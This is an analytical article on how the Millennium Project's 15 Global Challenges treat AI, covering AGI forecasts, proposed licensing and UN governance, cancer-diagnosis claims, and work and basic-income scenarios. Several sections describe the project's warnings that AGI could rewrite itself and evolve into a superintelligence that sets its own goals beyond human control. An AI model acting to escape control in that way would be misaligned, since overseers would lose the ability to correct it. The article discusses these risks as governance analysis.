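# Artificial intelligence in the Millennium Project's 15 Global Challenges

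## What are the 15 Global Challenges, and how are they compiled?

The 15 Global Challenges are a numbered list of questions about humanity's prospects, on subjects from climate change to global ethics. The Millennium Project, a non-profit futures-research think tank in Washington, D.C., maintains the list and revises it online and in its *State of the Future* reports. Version 19.1 appeared in 2017 and version 20.0 in September 2024. Jerome Glenn, a co-founder of the project and now its chief executive, is the lead author. Artificial intelligence (AI) is named in Challenge 6, on information technology, and comes up in the text of several others.

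The Millennium Project, a think tank, says it grew out of a feasibility study that ran from 1992 to 1995 with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the UN Development Programme and UNESCO, and that it opened in 1996. It does much of its work through Nodes, which are national or regional groups of people and institutions that find experts, translate questionnaires, hold interviews and workshops, and review text. In *State of the Future 19.1*, Glenn and Florescu (2017) thanked the project's 63 Nodes for their help, and The Millennium Project now counts 72.

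### How the list came about

The project's publications give different dates for the start of the list. The Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges* dates it to 1996, while Glenn and Florescu count from a series of studies that started in 1997. Other accounts give 1998. The sequence of steps in The Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges History* reconciles these dates.

In 1996–97, Millennium Project staff asked an international panel of futurists, scholars and decision-makers which issues mattered most for humanity. Through a literature review, interviews and several rounds of questionnaires, they identified 182 developments and 131 possible actions, which they condensed into 15 Global Issues. A year later they did the same for opportunities, condensing 180 developments and 213 actions into 15 Global Opportunities. In 1998 the project's planning committee decided to merge the two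 lists so that it would have one short list to follow over time, and the merger produced the 15 Global Challenges in 1998–99.

The project insists that arriving at 15 each time was pure coincidence, and it may have been. But the project's history contains no rule for grouping the 182 developments, so someone has to decide which belong together. The number of headings is therefore an editorial decision, as is placing AI under information technology and science instead of giving it its own heading.

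In shortened form, the current list covers:

1. sustainable development and climate change
2. clean water without conflict
3. the balance of population and resources
4. democracy emerging from authoritarian regimes
5. global foresight in decision-making
6. information and communications technologies, AI, big data and cloud computing that work for everyone
7. ethical market economies and the gap between rich and poor
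8. new and re-emerging diseases
9. education and learning
10. shared values and security strategies against ethnic conflict, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction
11. the changing status of women
12. transnational organised crime
13. energy
14. faster scientific and technological breakthroughs
15. ethics in global decisions

Every entry has a short overview of the situation, a list of proposed actions and notes on conditions in different regions. In 2017, the printed overviews were a few pages each. An online service called the Global Futures Intelligence System then supplemented them with the equivalent of 100 to 300 pages per Challenge, along with news feeds, data sets and discussion areas.

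### How an edition is put together

Revision begins with scanning, the steady collection of news, reports and data relevant to a Challenge. The team adds results from its more than 70 studies, many of which use the Delphi questionnaire technique. Interns look up figures, and more than 50 of them contributed data to the latest edition. Glenn leads the drafting. More than 30 expert reviewers then read the drafts, and the chairs of the Nodes send regional updates and comments. The Millennium Project says the team also used AI tools "as needed" to refine the text of the latest edition, but it does not name the tools. Glenn and Florescu trace the proposed actions to Delphi studies, news feeds, reviewers' remarks and readers' responses to earlier reports.

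The 2017 edition left many of its references out of print because readers could follow the links in the online system. That system later broke down, and The Millennium Project says the faults cannot be corrected. As a result, readers can no longer trace much of the 2017 data to its sources.

### Real-Time Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, developed the Delphi method to gather expert judgment without the problems of a meeting, where the loudest person can prevail and people are reluctant to back down in front of colleagues. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, identifies anonymity and feedback as the method's two essentials. Theodore Gordon co-wrote the first published Delphi study in 1964 and has worked with Glenn since the feasibility study. In the classic version, the organisers send experts a questionnaire, summarise the answers and the reasons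 behind the extreme ones, send the summary back, and repeat the process, which can take months.

Gordon's Real-Time Delphi eliminates the rounds. Suppose the organisers ask in what year driverless lorries will carry half of a country's road freight. Ana enters 2032, Ben 2035 and Chioma 2050, and Chioma adds that insurers will cause delays. The group average is 2039. Dov then answers 2039, so the average doesn't change. The next day Ana returns, reads Chioma's comment and changes her answer to 2040, which raises the average to 2041. Nobody has to wait for a round to close, and the organisers end up with a range of dates and a set of reasons.

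One drawback of this speed is that Ana first answered with no group responses to see, while Dov could consider three people's. Steiner, in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, describes this effect in a similar tool, where each expert reacts to slightly different group results depending on when they join. If Ana never comes back, Chioma's argument cannot affect her answer. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study*, reported that an early trial, on energy scenarios for the Millennium Project, gave information as rich as the slower method would. Gordon invented the faster method, and he was judging the richness of the information rather than the accuracy of the forecasts.

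### The State of the Future Index

The project also tracks global conditions with a single measure over time, the State of the Future Index (SOFI), which Gordon developed in 2000–01. The 2024 edition combines 29 indicators, including infant mortality, literacy, income inequality, terrorism incidents and carbon dioxide. For each indicator, the staff take at least 20 years of data, fit a curve and extend it about ten years ahead. Expert panels judge which indicators to include, how much weight to give each, and what the best and worst plausible values would be in a decade. For *2030 State of the Future Index*, Di Berardo (2022) invited futurists, scientists, policymakers and consultants to one such panel. The 2017 index showed the world improving at a rate of 1.14% for the following decade, down from 3.14% for 1990 to 2017. The 2024 index suggests that the human condition will be better in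 2035 than today if the trends continue.

None of the 29 variables listed in The Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index* measures AI. The closest are research and development spending as a share of GDP, patent applications by residents, and the share of people who use the Internet. AI could also affect other indicators, especially unemployment and inequality, but a curve fitted to two decades of data shows such effects only after they have changed the data.

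Abeyagoonasekera, one of the project's senior fellows, recalls in the commentary *State of the Future 20.0* that the project warned of a possible pandemic as early as 1997. The staff later computed the index with pre-pandemic data and again, using the same variables, with data that included COVID-19, and the outlook was noticeably worse in the second version. A danger can therefore appear in the project's written work for 20 years without affecting the index, and AI is in roughly that position now.

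The Millennium Project acknowledges that calculating the index involves many subjective choices, that gains in one area can hide losses in another, and that "the apparent precision of the graph should not be mistaken for accuracy."

### Three kinds of AI

Glenn divides AI into narrow, general and super types, and nearly everything the project writes about it depends on this division. The definitions below follow the executive summary of The Millennium Project's *State of the Future 20.0*.

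Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) means tools with limited purposes, such as diagnosing cancer or driving a car. The 2024 edition also classes generative AI, which answers questions, writes code and summarises reports, as ANI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in Glenn's view did not yet exist in 2024, would learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on many novel problems as well as humans or better. Given an objective, it might query databases, telephone people and rewrite itself to gain a new ability. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would set its own goals and act independently of human control, in ways humans could not understand.

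Glenn and Florescu had used the same three names in 2017, when narrow AI still meant "single-purpose" AI, a description that does not fit chatbots well.

Glenn's definition of AGI combines breadth, autonomy and self-modification, but a system could have one of these without the others. It is unclear, for example, how to classify a system that handles a huge range of problems but never changes its own code. The line between AGI and ASI also depends less on intelligence than the names suggest. An AGI may itself exceed human abilities, and ASI differs mainly in choosing its own goals. A machine far more intelligent than any person that still followed instructions would therefore probably count as AGI. That may be a sensible distinction for a think tank concerned with governance, since governments stand to lose control of a system that chooses its own goals. But forecasts about AGI in Glenn's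 sense cannot simply be compared with other people's forecasts about AGI.

### Objections and replies

The project says all 15 Challenges are equally important. It compares them to the systems of the body, where the circulatory system matters no more and no less than the nervous system. That is true of healthy bodies, but a doctor with an injured patient still has to decide what to treat first, and a government with a budget also has to set priorities. Because the list doesn't rank the Challenges, it can't be used to decide whether AI deserves attention before water or organised crime.

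In practice, Glenn does rank the challenges, though not in the list itself. The 2024 executive summary describes the governance of AGI as possibly "the most complex, difficult management problem humanity has ever faced", which is hard to reconcile with treating all 15 challenges as equally important. The index assigns weights to indicators, but AI is not one of them. The high priority given to AI therefore rests on the authors' judgment and on separate studies of AGI experts, not on the list or the index's curve.

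The Millennium Project's claim that improvement in one Challenge benefits the others is often true, but progress on one can also make another worse. The 2024 summary describes people growing healthier and wealthier at the expense of the environment. It also expects trends in synthetic biology, materials science and AI to let a lone individual build a weapon of mass destruction one day, in which case progress on Challenge 14 makes Challenge 10 worse. For AI, the most important thing to know about these connections is whether progress helps or harms the other Challenges.

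The project's Nodes pick the experts, and those experts suggest others. Gordon warns in his own handbook chapter that recruiting by recommendation can turn up cliques, and that institutions recommend only people they already know. He also says that a panel's results are the opinion of that particular group, "no more, no less". The project has drawn on more than 4,500 contributors over the years, but a large network can still consist of like-minded people. A Delphi study can gather ideas and arguments without a representative sample, but it would need one to support the project's repeated claim that there is more consensus about the Challenges, and the actions to address them, than the news media convey.

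A record of successful forecasts would answer much of this. Gordon offers what he calls a cursory review of the 1964 study, with no scoring rule. He finds that its 82 panellists did well on automated language translation and organ transplants and badly on fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. Under Challenge 5, on foresight, Glenn and Florescu regret that the work of futures research "has not been systematically evaluated and applied to improve its quality" or to show its effect on decisions. Their criticism covers the whole field, including their own report.

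Reviewers have not filled the gap. Calof and Smith (2018), in *State of the future V19 and the global futures system*, praise the breadth of the work and the number of participants. They open with endorsements from world leaders, treating these as evidence of impact, and do not check any earlier forecast against events. Futures research is also a small field. Victor Motti reviewed version 20.0 for *Human Futures*, the magazine of the World Futures Studies Federation. According to The Millennium Project (2024), the same issue placed the project among the top ten futures organisations. Motti is the federation's executive director, and the federation helps the project run its annual World Futures Day. The "Book Review" of the same report in Human Futures (2025) is an advertisement that includes an address for orders. These reviews may be right to praise the project, but they are not an outside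 audit of it.

Glenn and Florescu argue that critics should not expect too much of the Challenges. They write that a complete description of the world's situation is impossible, and that the proposed actions are "a menu of options" to be adapted to local conditions. The framework offers a way to see connections. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the actions come without priorities or costs. The connections are useful for AI, which the 2017 text links to ageing, inequality and decision-making, subjects that a report on technology alone might have left out.

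The defence is weaker when the project makes predictions. The Millennium Project (2024) wrote in its press release for version 20.0 that "we may have just three years to get it right", referring to the transition to AGI. Even with the "may", that is a forecast with a deadline of September 2027.

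## How has AI's place in the science and technology challenges changed?

A dozen years earlier, the executive summary of The Millennium Project's *State of the Future 2012* did not mention AI in its paragraphs on communications and science. The first covered mobile phones and Internet users, and the second covered 3D printers, synthetic biology and swarms of tiny robots. The summary's closest reference to AI is a remark that computer systems increasingly make civilisation's day-to-day decisions, much as the autonomic nervous system runs the body.

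The Millennium Project feared losing control of technology before it became interested in AI. In 2005, when Times Higher Education published *Technology could grow beyond human control, warns Millennium report*, the project's hopes for science rested on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. *Millennium project seeks contributions to global challenges survey*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, quotes a Challenge 14 text on how the four together would "dramatically increase individual and group performance". Much of both the hope and the fear later shifted to AI.

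### From "convergence" to "artificial intelligence"

Until the 2015–16 edition, Challenge 6 was how "the global convergence of information and communications technologies" could work for everyone. Convergence meant telephones, computers and broadcasting merging into one network. The phrase came from the 1997–98 list of opportunities, which Glenn reproduces in BBVA OpenMind's *15 global challenges for the next decades*. This wording lent itself to a discussion of access. Wallis's 2012 article on the Challenge in The Conversation discussed the uneven distribution of broadband and did not mention AI.

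Glenn and Florescu, in *2015-16 State of the Future*, kept the challenge's title but described a race to make AI and supercomputing power available to everyone. In 2017 they rewrote the title to cover information and communications technologies "along with machine intelligence, big data, and cloud computing", though that volume's table of contents and page headings still have the old wording. By version 20.0 "artificial intelligence" had replaced "machine intelligence", and The Millennium Project's *New Video on Global Challenge 6* (2024) gives the new title in full. The two phrases mean the same thing, so the subject changed in 2017. That change was a bigger step than it looks. Glenn recalls that the project had kept its titles fixed from 1999 to 2012 because its Finnish representatives wanted a stable list for measuring their country's progress.

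The dates for AGI changed as well. In 2017 Glenn and Florescu wrote that AGI "might not be possible, but some expect it by 2030". An earlier web version of The Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 6*, probably from 2022 or early 2023 judging by its figures, adds a paragraph that puts AGI 10 to 15 years away, if anyone ever develops it, which means between 2032 and 2038. The 2017 sentence, with its 2030 date, remains further down the page. The current version, online in August 2026 with data from spring 2024, omits the doubt about whether AGI is possible. It reports that "some think" AGI could arrive within five years, so by about 2029, though its opening paragraph refers to AGI possibly arriving within ten years.

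The table compares the editions. Challenge 14 has the same title in all of them.

| Edition | Challenge 6 title | Timing of AGI | Main proposals on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | "convergence" of communications technologies | None in the summary's science and communications paragraphs | None in those paragraphs |
| Version 19.1 (2017) | "machine intelligence" added | Might not be possible; some expect it by 2030 | Research to keep superintelligence from evolving against human interests; exploring a global agreement on AI |
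| Web text, about 2022–23 | "machine intelligence" | 10 to 15 years, but also "by 2030" | Starting to design global governance for AGI |
| Version 20.0 summary (2024) | "artificial intelligence" | Within this decade | National and supranational governance systems, begun now |
| Online, August–September 2026 | "artificial intelligence" | Within five years (Challenge 6); "in a few years" (Challenge 14) | UN convention, AI agency with enforcement powers, national licensing |

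In calendar years, the forecasts changed less than their wording suggests. They went from 2030 to the mid-2030s and back to about 2029, so the people Glenn and Florescu called "some" in 2017 expected nearly the same date as the "some" of 2024. The project became more worried, but it does not identify either group on these pages or give the share of experts who disagreed, so readers can't tell how far expert opinion had moved.

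The Millennium Project reports a forecast that global investment in AGI will reach $200 billion by 2025, though by its own account AGI did not yet exist. Its earlier web text gave $50 billion by 2023. The $200 billion matches the bank Goldman Sachs's forecast for AI of every kind, in *AI investment forecast to approach $200 billion globally by 2025* (2023). The project is usually careful to distinguish narrow from general AI, but here it seems to have applied a forecast for all AI to AGI alone, which makes AGI development look much better funded than the source supports.

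### AI as an accelerator of science

Challenge 14 is how to accelerate scientific and technological breakthroughs "to improve the human condition", and The Millennium Project's *New Video on Global Challenge 14* (2025) confirms that the title did not change in version 20.0. The question comes from another entry on the 1997–98 list of opportunities. It assumes that faster breakthroughs are better, provided that people benefit.

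In 2012 the accelerators of science were computational chemistry, biology and physics, which sped up with Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. AI joined the Challenge 14 summary in the 2015–16 edition as one of ten or so technologies that would combine to make the previous 25 years seem slow. In 2017 Glenn and Florescu also put AI in the opening sentence, as a cause of faster science. This role differs from that of a research product such as a drone, because software that picks the next experiment changes how quickly research can produce anything.

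The current text, The Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 14*, adds "automated research workflows" to the list of causes and reports that in materials science, AI and laboratory automation are cutting the time for synthesis and testing from months to days. Without these tools, a chemist looking for a better battery material might make a sample, test it and think about the result before making another, with days or weeks between attempts. If software proposes each recipe and laboratory machines mix and measure, the next attempt can start as soon as the last result arrives. The project does not name a laboratory or a material, so the figure is more an indication of the gain the project expects than a typical result.

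The Challenge also covers AI in robots. The project reasons that since AI will increasingly control robots, there could be three kinds of robot to match its three kinds of AI. A robot run by narrow AI might weld car doors or repair one type of cell. An AGI robot sent to repair a space station could encounter an unforeseen fault, work out a fix and write the code for it. An ASI robot would decide for itself whether the station was worth repairing. The project imagines all three kinds at every size, from machines inside the body to robots that build cities in orbit.

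This mostly applies the old classification to robots, and the project offers no dates or evidence for the second and third kinds. The classification is still useful because it implies that, if the category depends on the software, an update could move a robot from one category to another overnight with no visible change to the machine. A safety inspector who had approved the hardware would need to reassess the robot.

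### AI as a danger

When Rejeski, Bezold and Glenn presented *2015-16 State of the Future* in Washington, one slide listed twelve future dangers, including AGI evolving destructively beyond human control, an asteroid strike and a weakening of the Earth's magnetic poles. The 2017 text of Challenge 14 covers the AGI danger in two sentences, after synthetic organisms that escape and the "gray goo" of endlessly self-copying nanomachines. Glenn and Florescu wrote that AGI could evolve beyond human control and understanding, and added that some thinkers regard AI as a natural next step in evolution.

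The current wording differs only slightly. In 2017, the Millennium Project warned that AGI itself might escape control. It now warns that "un-regulated" AGI could evolve into an artificial superintelligence beyond control. The new wording gives governments a role, which suits a think tank that writes for them. It also implies that regulation would work, but neither Challenge argues for that. A regulated AGI that can rewrite its own code might still change in ways its regulators did not foresee.

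### From a research proposal to licences

In 2017, only one of the seven actions under Challenge 14 was about AI: "Support research to prevent future artificial super intelligence evolving against human interests." This action would have cost some money and required nothing of AI companies. Challenge 6 had a similarly mild proposal, to "explore elements" of a global agreement on AI.

Two of the twelve actions now under Challenge 14 are about AI. That is hardly a larger share than before, but the actions are much stronger. The first is a UN convention with rules for both narrow and general AI. National AI agencies would work with a UN agency that has "enforcement mechanisms" and that the project describes as a hybrid of humans and AI with many kinds of stakeholders. The second is national licensing of AGI, which would require the "right" initial conditions, rules and guidelines so that superintelligence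 does not emerge against human interests.

The argument for licensing AI in advance depends mostly on the idea of "initial conditions". If a system can change itself, its later behaviour depends on how it started, and people may have less influence over it with every change. So the time to impose requirements is before anyone switches it on. Ordinary product law often applies only after harm has occurred, which is little use if the harm is a permanent loss of control. The argument is good, but it would be better if the project explained what the right initial conditions are.

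The two Challenges also differ on which systems would need a licence. Suppose a company builds a system that can do thousands of office jobs but never alters its own code. Under Challenge 14, the company might not need a licence, because its system falls short of Glenn's definition of AGI. Challenge 6 proposes licences for "AI and AGI", which would cover this company and, read literally, a clinic that uses software to measure moles. Neither text gives a threshold or test for deciding which systems need a licence.

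The challenges also differ on the international agency. Under Challenge 6 it would "coordinate national systems", while under Challenge 14 it could enforce rules in cooperation with nations. An agency with enforcement powers might be able to stop a government from licensing a risky system, rather than only ask why it had done so. Governments would care a great deal about this difference, and the project will have to choose one version if it wants a treaty text that they can negotiate.

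The licensing proposal also fits awkwardly under a title about accelerating breakthroughs, because licensing AGI would delay or prevent some of them. The project could argue that a slower route to AGI is worth it if narrow AI keeps speeding up medicine and materials research in the meantime. That seems sensible, but Challenge 14 doesn't include this argument.

### A public system for following science

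The current Challenge 14 page opens with a proposal for a global collective intelligence system on science and technology. The system would track advances, forecast their consequences and record a range of opinions, so that governments could base incentives on this information. The proposal was already in the 2012 summary and is older than any of the page's AI proposals.

If a laboratory published a cheaper way to assemble long strands of DNA, software could flag the paper and specialists could add the consequences they expect, such as quicker vaccines and easier access to dangerous viruses. Some might disagree about the timing and give their reasons. A legislator drafting rules on screening DNA orders could then read the whole exchange, when she might otherwise have had only a newspaper article and a lobbyist's letter. People would supply much of the judgement in this process, though AI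 could do some of the sorting.

The project argues that the system is needed because no global capacity for technology assessment exists. Technical standards bodies cover parts of the field, and the UN has been developing a Futures Lab to report on global risks. In 2017 Glenn and Florescu preferred an online public system to an intergovernmental body like UNESCO. The project now wants both an online system and a UN agency for AI.

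An older web overview of The Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 14* listed two conditions for counting the Challenge as seriously addressed. Research for social needs had to receive as much money as research on weapons, and an international science organisation had to be routinely feeding knowledge into research priorities and legislation.

The main difficulty is keeping such a system running. In 2017 Glenn and Florescu offered the project's own online system as "an early example" of what they had in mind, but it has since broken down beyond repair. A worldwide version would need far more staff and money for decades. The project now counts "link rot", the gradual failure of web addresses, among the threats to scientific progress.

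### The executive summaries

AI is near the front of both the 2017 and the 2024 executive summaries, but it gets very different amounts of space. In 2017 Glenn and Florescu gave it one paragraph of about 50 words. They wrote that AI and quantum computing would speed each other up, and that the process could outrun human control. After that, AI appears in passing under subjects including cities, jobs, education and ethics, and the term AGI does not appear.

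The 2024 summary has four consecutive paragraphs on AI, which total more than 500 words, about a quarter of its length. In them, the Millennium Project defines the three kinds of AI, says that AGI could arrive within this decade, and warns that thousands of unregulated AGIs might together give rise to a superintelligence. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls creating AGI before solving its governance "a fatal mistake for human civilization". It also says the transition will require enormous amounts of energy unless someone finds a better approach than large language models.

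Through all these revisions, the project kept the idea that people might need AI to manage large problems. In the 2015–16 summary, Glenn and Florescu suggested that future AI might be needed if leaders failed to make decisions on the necessary scale. In 2017 they thought the world's cities might be getting too complex to manage without AI, and by 2024 this concern had widened to civilisation as a whole. So the project came to see AI as more necessary and more dangerous over the same years, which probably explains why it asks for licences and treaties rather than a ban.

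### Does AI diagnose cancer better than doctors?

The boldest factual claim about AI in Challenge 14 became stronger as the project revised the text. The older overview, with data from about 2015, describes IBM's Watson computer as a tool for "speeding far more precise diagnosis and therapy for cancer". In 2017 Glenn and Florescu wrote that Watson "already diagnoses cancer better than doctors". They gave no reference, although the sentences before and after this one both have footnotes. Under Challenge 7 in the same volume, they made the narrower claim that algorithms outperformed humans in "some forms" of medical diagnosis. The current page makes the claim about cancer diagnosis for "artificial intelligence" in general and no longer mentions Watson in that sentence.

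Watson's record doesn't support the 2017 claim. Its best-known cancer product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and put it on hold in 2016 without bringing it into clinical use. In *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*, an article for the health news site STAT, Ross and Swetlitz (2018) reported that specialists had found serious faults in Watson's advice. In one test case, the patient was already bleeding severely and Watson suggested a drug that can cause haemorrhage. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

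The later, broader claim has better evidence behind it, but that evidence supports something narrower. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%, and the AI group had no more false alarms. The trial compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not, for one cancer, at the screening stage. The project could fairly write that AI helps radiologists find more breast cancers, but "better than doctors" suggests that AI could replace them, which the trial did not test.

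### The AGI dates and the AI of late 2026

In September 2026 the Challenge 14 page still presented GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a sign of how far AI had come. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2. The page also listed IBM's 1,000-qubit quantum chip as planned for 2023, although the project's Challenge 6 page described the finished chip, which has 1,121 qubits. The Challenge 6 page was also out of date in places. Its example of the transition from narrow to general AI was Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system that could perform about 600 tasks. It also repeated the 2017 story that Facebook shut down bots that had invented their own language. The researchers actually adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that negotiated in ordinary English.

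An undated forecast can mislead readers more than an old example can. Someone who reads in late 2026 that AGI "could arrive in a few years" will naturally count from 2026, but the text dates from about 2024. The predicted date moves a year later for every year the page stays up, so the forecast can never turn out to be wrong.

Counted from 2024, the forecasts look stronger now than when the project made them. Glenn's definition of AGI requires, among other things, that a system handle novel problems and act autonomously. On novelty, OpenAI's AI in October 2026 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a key assumption in theoretical computer science about how long one logic problem takes to solve. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. On autonomy, the evaluation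 organisation METR measures the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long skilled humans need for them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

But these abilities are uneven. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, estimated that its agents succeeded unaided in 79% of the jobs its researchers gave them in monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves its models to users. Whether such systems edit their own code depends on which code counts as theirs. They write new tools for themselves while they work, and they write much of the software that companies use to build their successors, but people still direct and review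 that work. AGI has probably not arrived under a strict reading of Glenn's definition, though some of these systems would already qualify under a looser one. The forecast of AGI "by 2030", which Glenn and Florescu attributed to "some" in 2017, now looks far more plausible than their warning that AGI might not be possible.

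## What does the framework say about AI, work and ethics?

The Millennium Project's forecasts about AGI bear most directly on jobs. The project covers jobs under Challenge 7, on how ethical market economies can narrow the gap between rich and poor, and in a separate study called Work/Technology 2050. Challenge 15 covers the ethics of letting AI make decisions.

### From cheaper machines to unemployment

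Glenn and Florescu argued in 2017 that labour costs are rising while the costs of AI and robots are falling, so employers will replace people with machines. Money once paid as wages then goes to the owners of the machines. They wrote that structural unemployment, which is joblessness that lasts because the work itself has gone, "seems inevitable" without new approaches to economics and work. Challenge 14 includes a similar remark that technological change may destroy more jobs than it creates.

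Suppose a warehouse pays a packer $40,000 a year, and a robot that does the same work costs $60,000 a year to lease and maintain, so the packer keeps the job. Five years later the packer earns $44,000 and the robot costs $30,000, so the warehouse saves $14,000 a year for every packer it replaces. Customers may get some of that through lower prices, and the owner keeps the rest.

The argument is less convincing about what happens to the packer next. If thousands of packers lose their jobs and compete for other work, wages fall, and some employers again find people cheaper than machines. The result could be low pay rather than unemployment. Unemployment would last only if something held wages up, or if machines became so cheap that nobody could live on a competing wage. Challenge 7 also recommends higher minimum wages, which would help the packers who keep their jobs but make the robot worth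 leasing sooner. Glenn and Florescu don't discuss this conflict.

Many economists object that earlier predictions of mass technological unemployment were wrong. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) gives the example of cash machines. Their number in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling services.

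Glenn replies to this objection in the preface to the final report on the work study, published by The Millennium Project (2019). He accepts that earlier technological revolutions created more jobs than they destroyed, and gives seven reasons why this one may differ. Most are about speed. He argues that change is accelerating, has few pauses, and spreads everywhere at once through the Internet. Such speed makes retraining harder, but new kinds of work could spread just as fast. Another of his reasons is that billions of people are now free to start things, which seems at least as likely to create jobs as to destroy them.

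Glenn's best reason is that machines can now learn how people do their work "and then do it better than you". The tellers kept their jobs because they could move to a task that the cash machine couldn't do. If a machine learns the new task as quickly as the teller does, the teller no longer has that option. This makes Glenn's case much stronger for AGI than for narrow AI. The Millennium Project's current web text, *Global Challenge 7*, reflects that difference in its notes on North America, where it predicts that narrow AI will reduce some jobs and AGI will eliminate many.

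### The proposed remedies

The project's best-known remedy is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Glenn and Florescu expected AI to make education, transport and medical care cheaper, so that people could live on a smaller payment. They also expected taxes on robots and other new technologies to help fund it. They thought these changes could make a basic income financially sustainable "possibly by 2030".

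The two parts of that plan conflict, because a tax on robots makes them more expensive, while cheap robots are supposed to bring prices down. A government would also have to decide what to tax. It can count the mechanical arms in a car factory, but software is harder to measure, since an accountant's program might do the work of three people one month and five the next.

Another remedy is to help workers buy shares in the machines that replace them. In one of Glenn's scenarios, a lorry drivers' union runs an online exchange that forecasts how many years a job has left and how much its members should save. A driver with eight years left who needs $40,000 for a stake in a driverless lorry would save $5,000 a year. This is a form of insurance, because the investment should pay off when the wages stop. But low-paid workers can save least, and a driver who invests in a lorry company that fails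 could lose both the job and the savings.

The project also proposes personal AI for the self-employed, which would search for customers overnight and offer its owner a choice of work in the morning. This was fanciful in 2017 but is much less so now. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) summarises a 2026 interview in which Glenn described a society where everybody uses personalised AI agents. However, finding customers would not be enough if the agent could also do the work, because its owner would then need something else to sell.

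### What has changed since 2017

Challenge 7's main paragraph on AI has hardly changed since 2017. The Millennium Project still argues that AI will spread everywhere because it will "reproduce and learn faster than humans". It also still gives 2030 as a possible date for an affordable basic income, though that date was 13 years away in 2017 and is now just over three years away.

The changes around that paragraph are more cautious. The project now writes that technology can "eventually" replace much of human labour, and that Finland, Canada and others "have conducted" basic-income trials, which were under way in 2017. Its list of things to tax now names robots, AI and synthetic biology, and it has added taxes on carbon and international financial transfers, and a 15% minimum corporate tax. Most of these additions were already in a 2023 version of The Millennium Project's *Global Challenge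 7*.

Glenn and Florescu cited the work study's scenarios to support the 2030 date. But in the scenarios where basic income succeeds, Glenn writes that most countries cannot afford it until the mid-2030s. The current page still gives the 2030 date but no longer cites the scenarios.

### The Work/Technology 2050 study

The study began with a search for questions that earlier research on the future of work had missed or answered badly. More than 300 experts from over 45 countries then suggested what the scenarios should consider. Glenn drafted three scenarios, which more than 450 futurists and others reviewed through Real-Time Delphi questionnaires. The project's Nodes took the finished scenarios to about 30 workshops in some 20 countries and asked participants what to do. The staff condensed the answers into 93 actions, which five more expert panels assessed.

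In *It's Complicated – A Mixed Bag*, countries adopt new technology unevenly, and some governments that introduce a basic income have to cut it during recessions. In *Political/Economic Turmoil – Future Despair*, politicians make no plans, and unemployment soars in the 2030s. In *If Humans Were Free – The Self-Actualization Economy*, governments prepare early, phase in a basic income and encourage people to work for themselves. Glenn assumes a workforce of 6 billion in 2050 in each scenario.

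| Billions of people in 2050 | Mixed Bag | Future Despair | Self-Actualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed by others | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| In the informal economy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unemployed or in transition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

As the top row shows, the best scenario has no more ordinary jobs than the worst. The two scenarios differ mainly in whether another 2 billion people can make a living by working for themselves, so the best outcome depends heavily on the personal AI agents and the basic income.

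Glenn compares these figures with the roughly 3 billion people employed early this century. He concludes that technology created at least as many jobs as it replaced in two of the scenarios, but not in *Future Despair*, where only 2 billion people are employed or self-employed. This comparison looks wrong because the 3 billion figure is close to the International Labour Organization's count of everyone in work, including the informal economy (work without contracts or legal protection), while Glenn leaves informal workers out of his 2050 totals. With them included, *Future Despair* would have 4 billion people in work, more than at the start of the century. The outcome would still be miserable, with a third of the workforce unemployed.

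The panels' ratings don't quite match Challenge 7 either. In The Millennium Project's *Results from the Real-Time Delphi on government actions* (2018), the panel on government had assessed 22 actions. The five it rated most effective were:

- a national agency to forecast and assess technology
- lifelong learning planned by government, employers and unions
- research on preventing conflict between technologically enhanced people and everyone else
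- training for politicians before they govern
- a global system for sharing resources by 2050

Neither a basic income nor a robot tax is among them, although basic income came first in the government list from the earlier workshops. Databases of future job skills made the top five for business and labour.

The project is now using the same method to study a wider question, how AGI could affect social coherence by 2035. According to *Deadline extended* (Di Berardo, 2026), experts have until 31 December 2026 to join the study, and its scenarios will again go to national workshops.

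### Can the best scenario pay for itself?

*The Self-Actualization Economy* is the most useful scenario to check because Glenn includes a budget. In his story, the US Congress considers a basic income of $20,000 a year in 2025 and rejects it. Opponents point out that it would cost about $6.7 trillion, as much as the federal budget. That budget forecast was good, since actual federal spending in fiscal year 2025 was about $7 trillion. Supporters reply that a child could receive a quarter of the adult payment, which would give a family of four $50,000 instead of $80,000.

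In Glenn's scenario, Congress passes a version of basic income in the early 2030s, once the cost of living has begun to fall. He assumes that by 2050, automated farms, cheap energy and AI-run cities have cut the basic income a person needs to a worldwide average of under $10,000 a year. He adds that this might have been impossible without free health care, urban transport, energy and education. But part of the saving from free services only moves costs from households to the government. Rent is another difficulty, because cheaper software doesn't create more land where people want to live.

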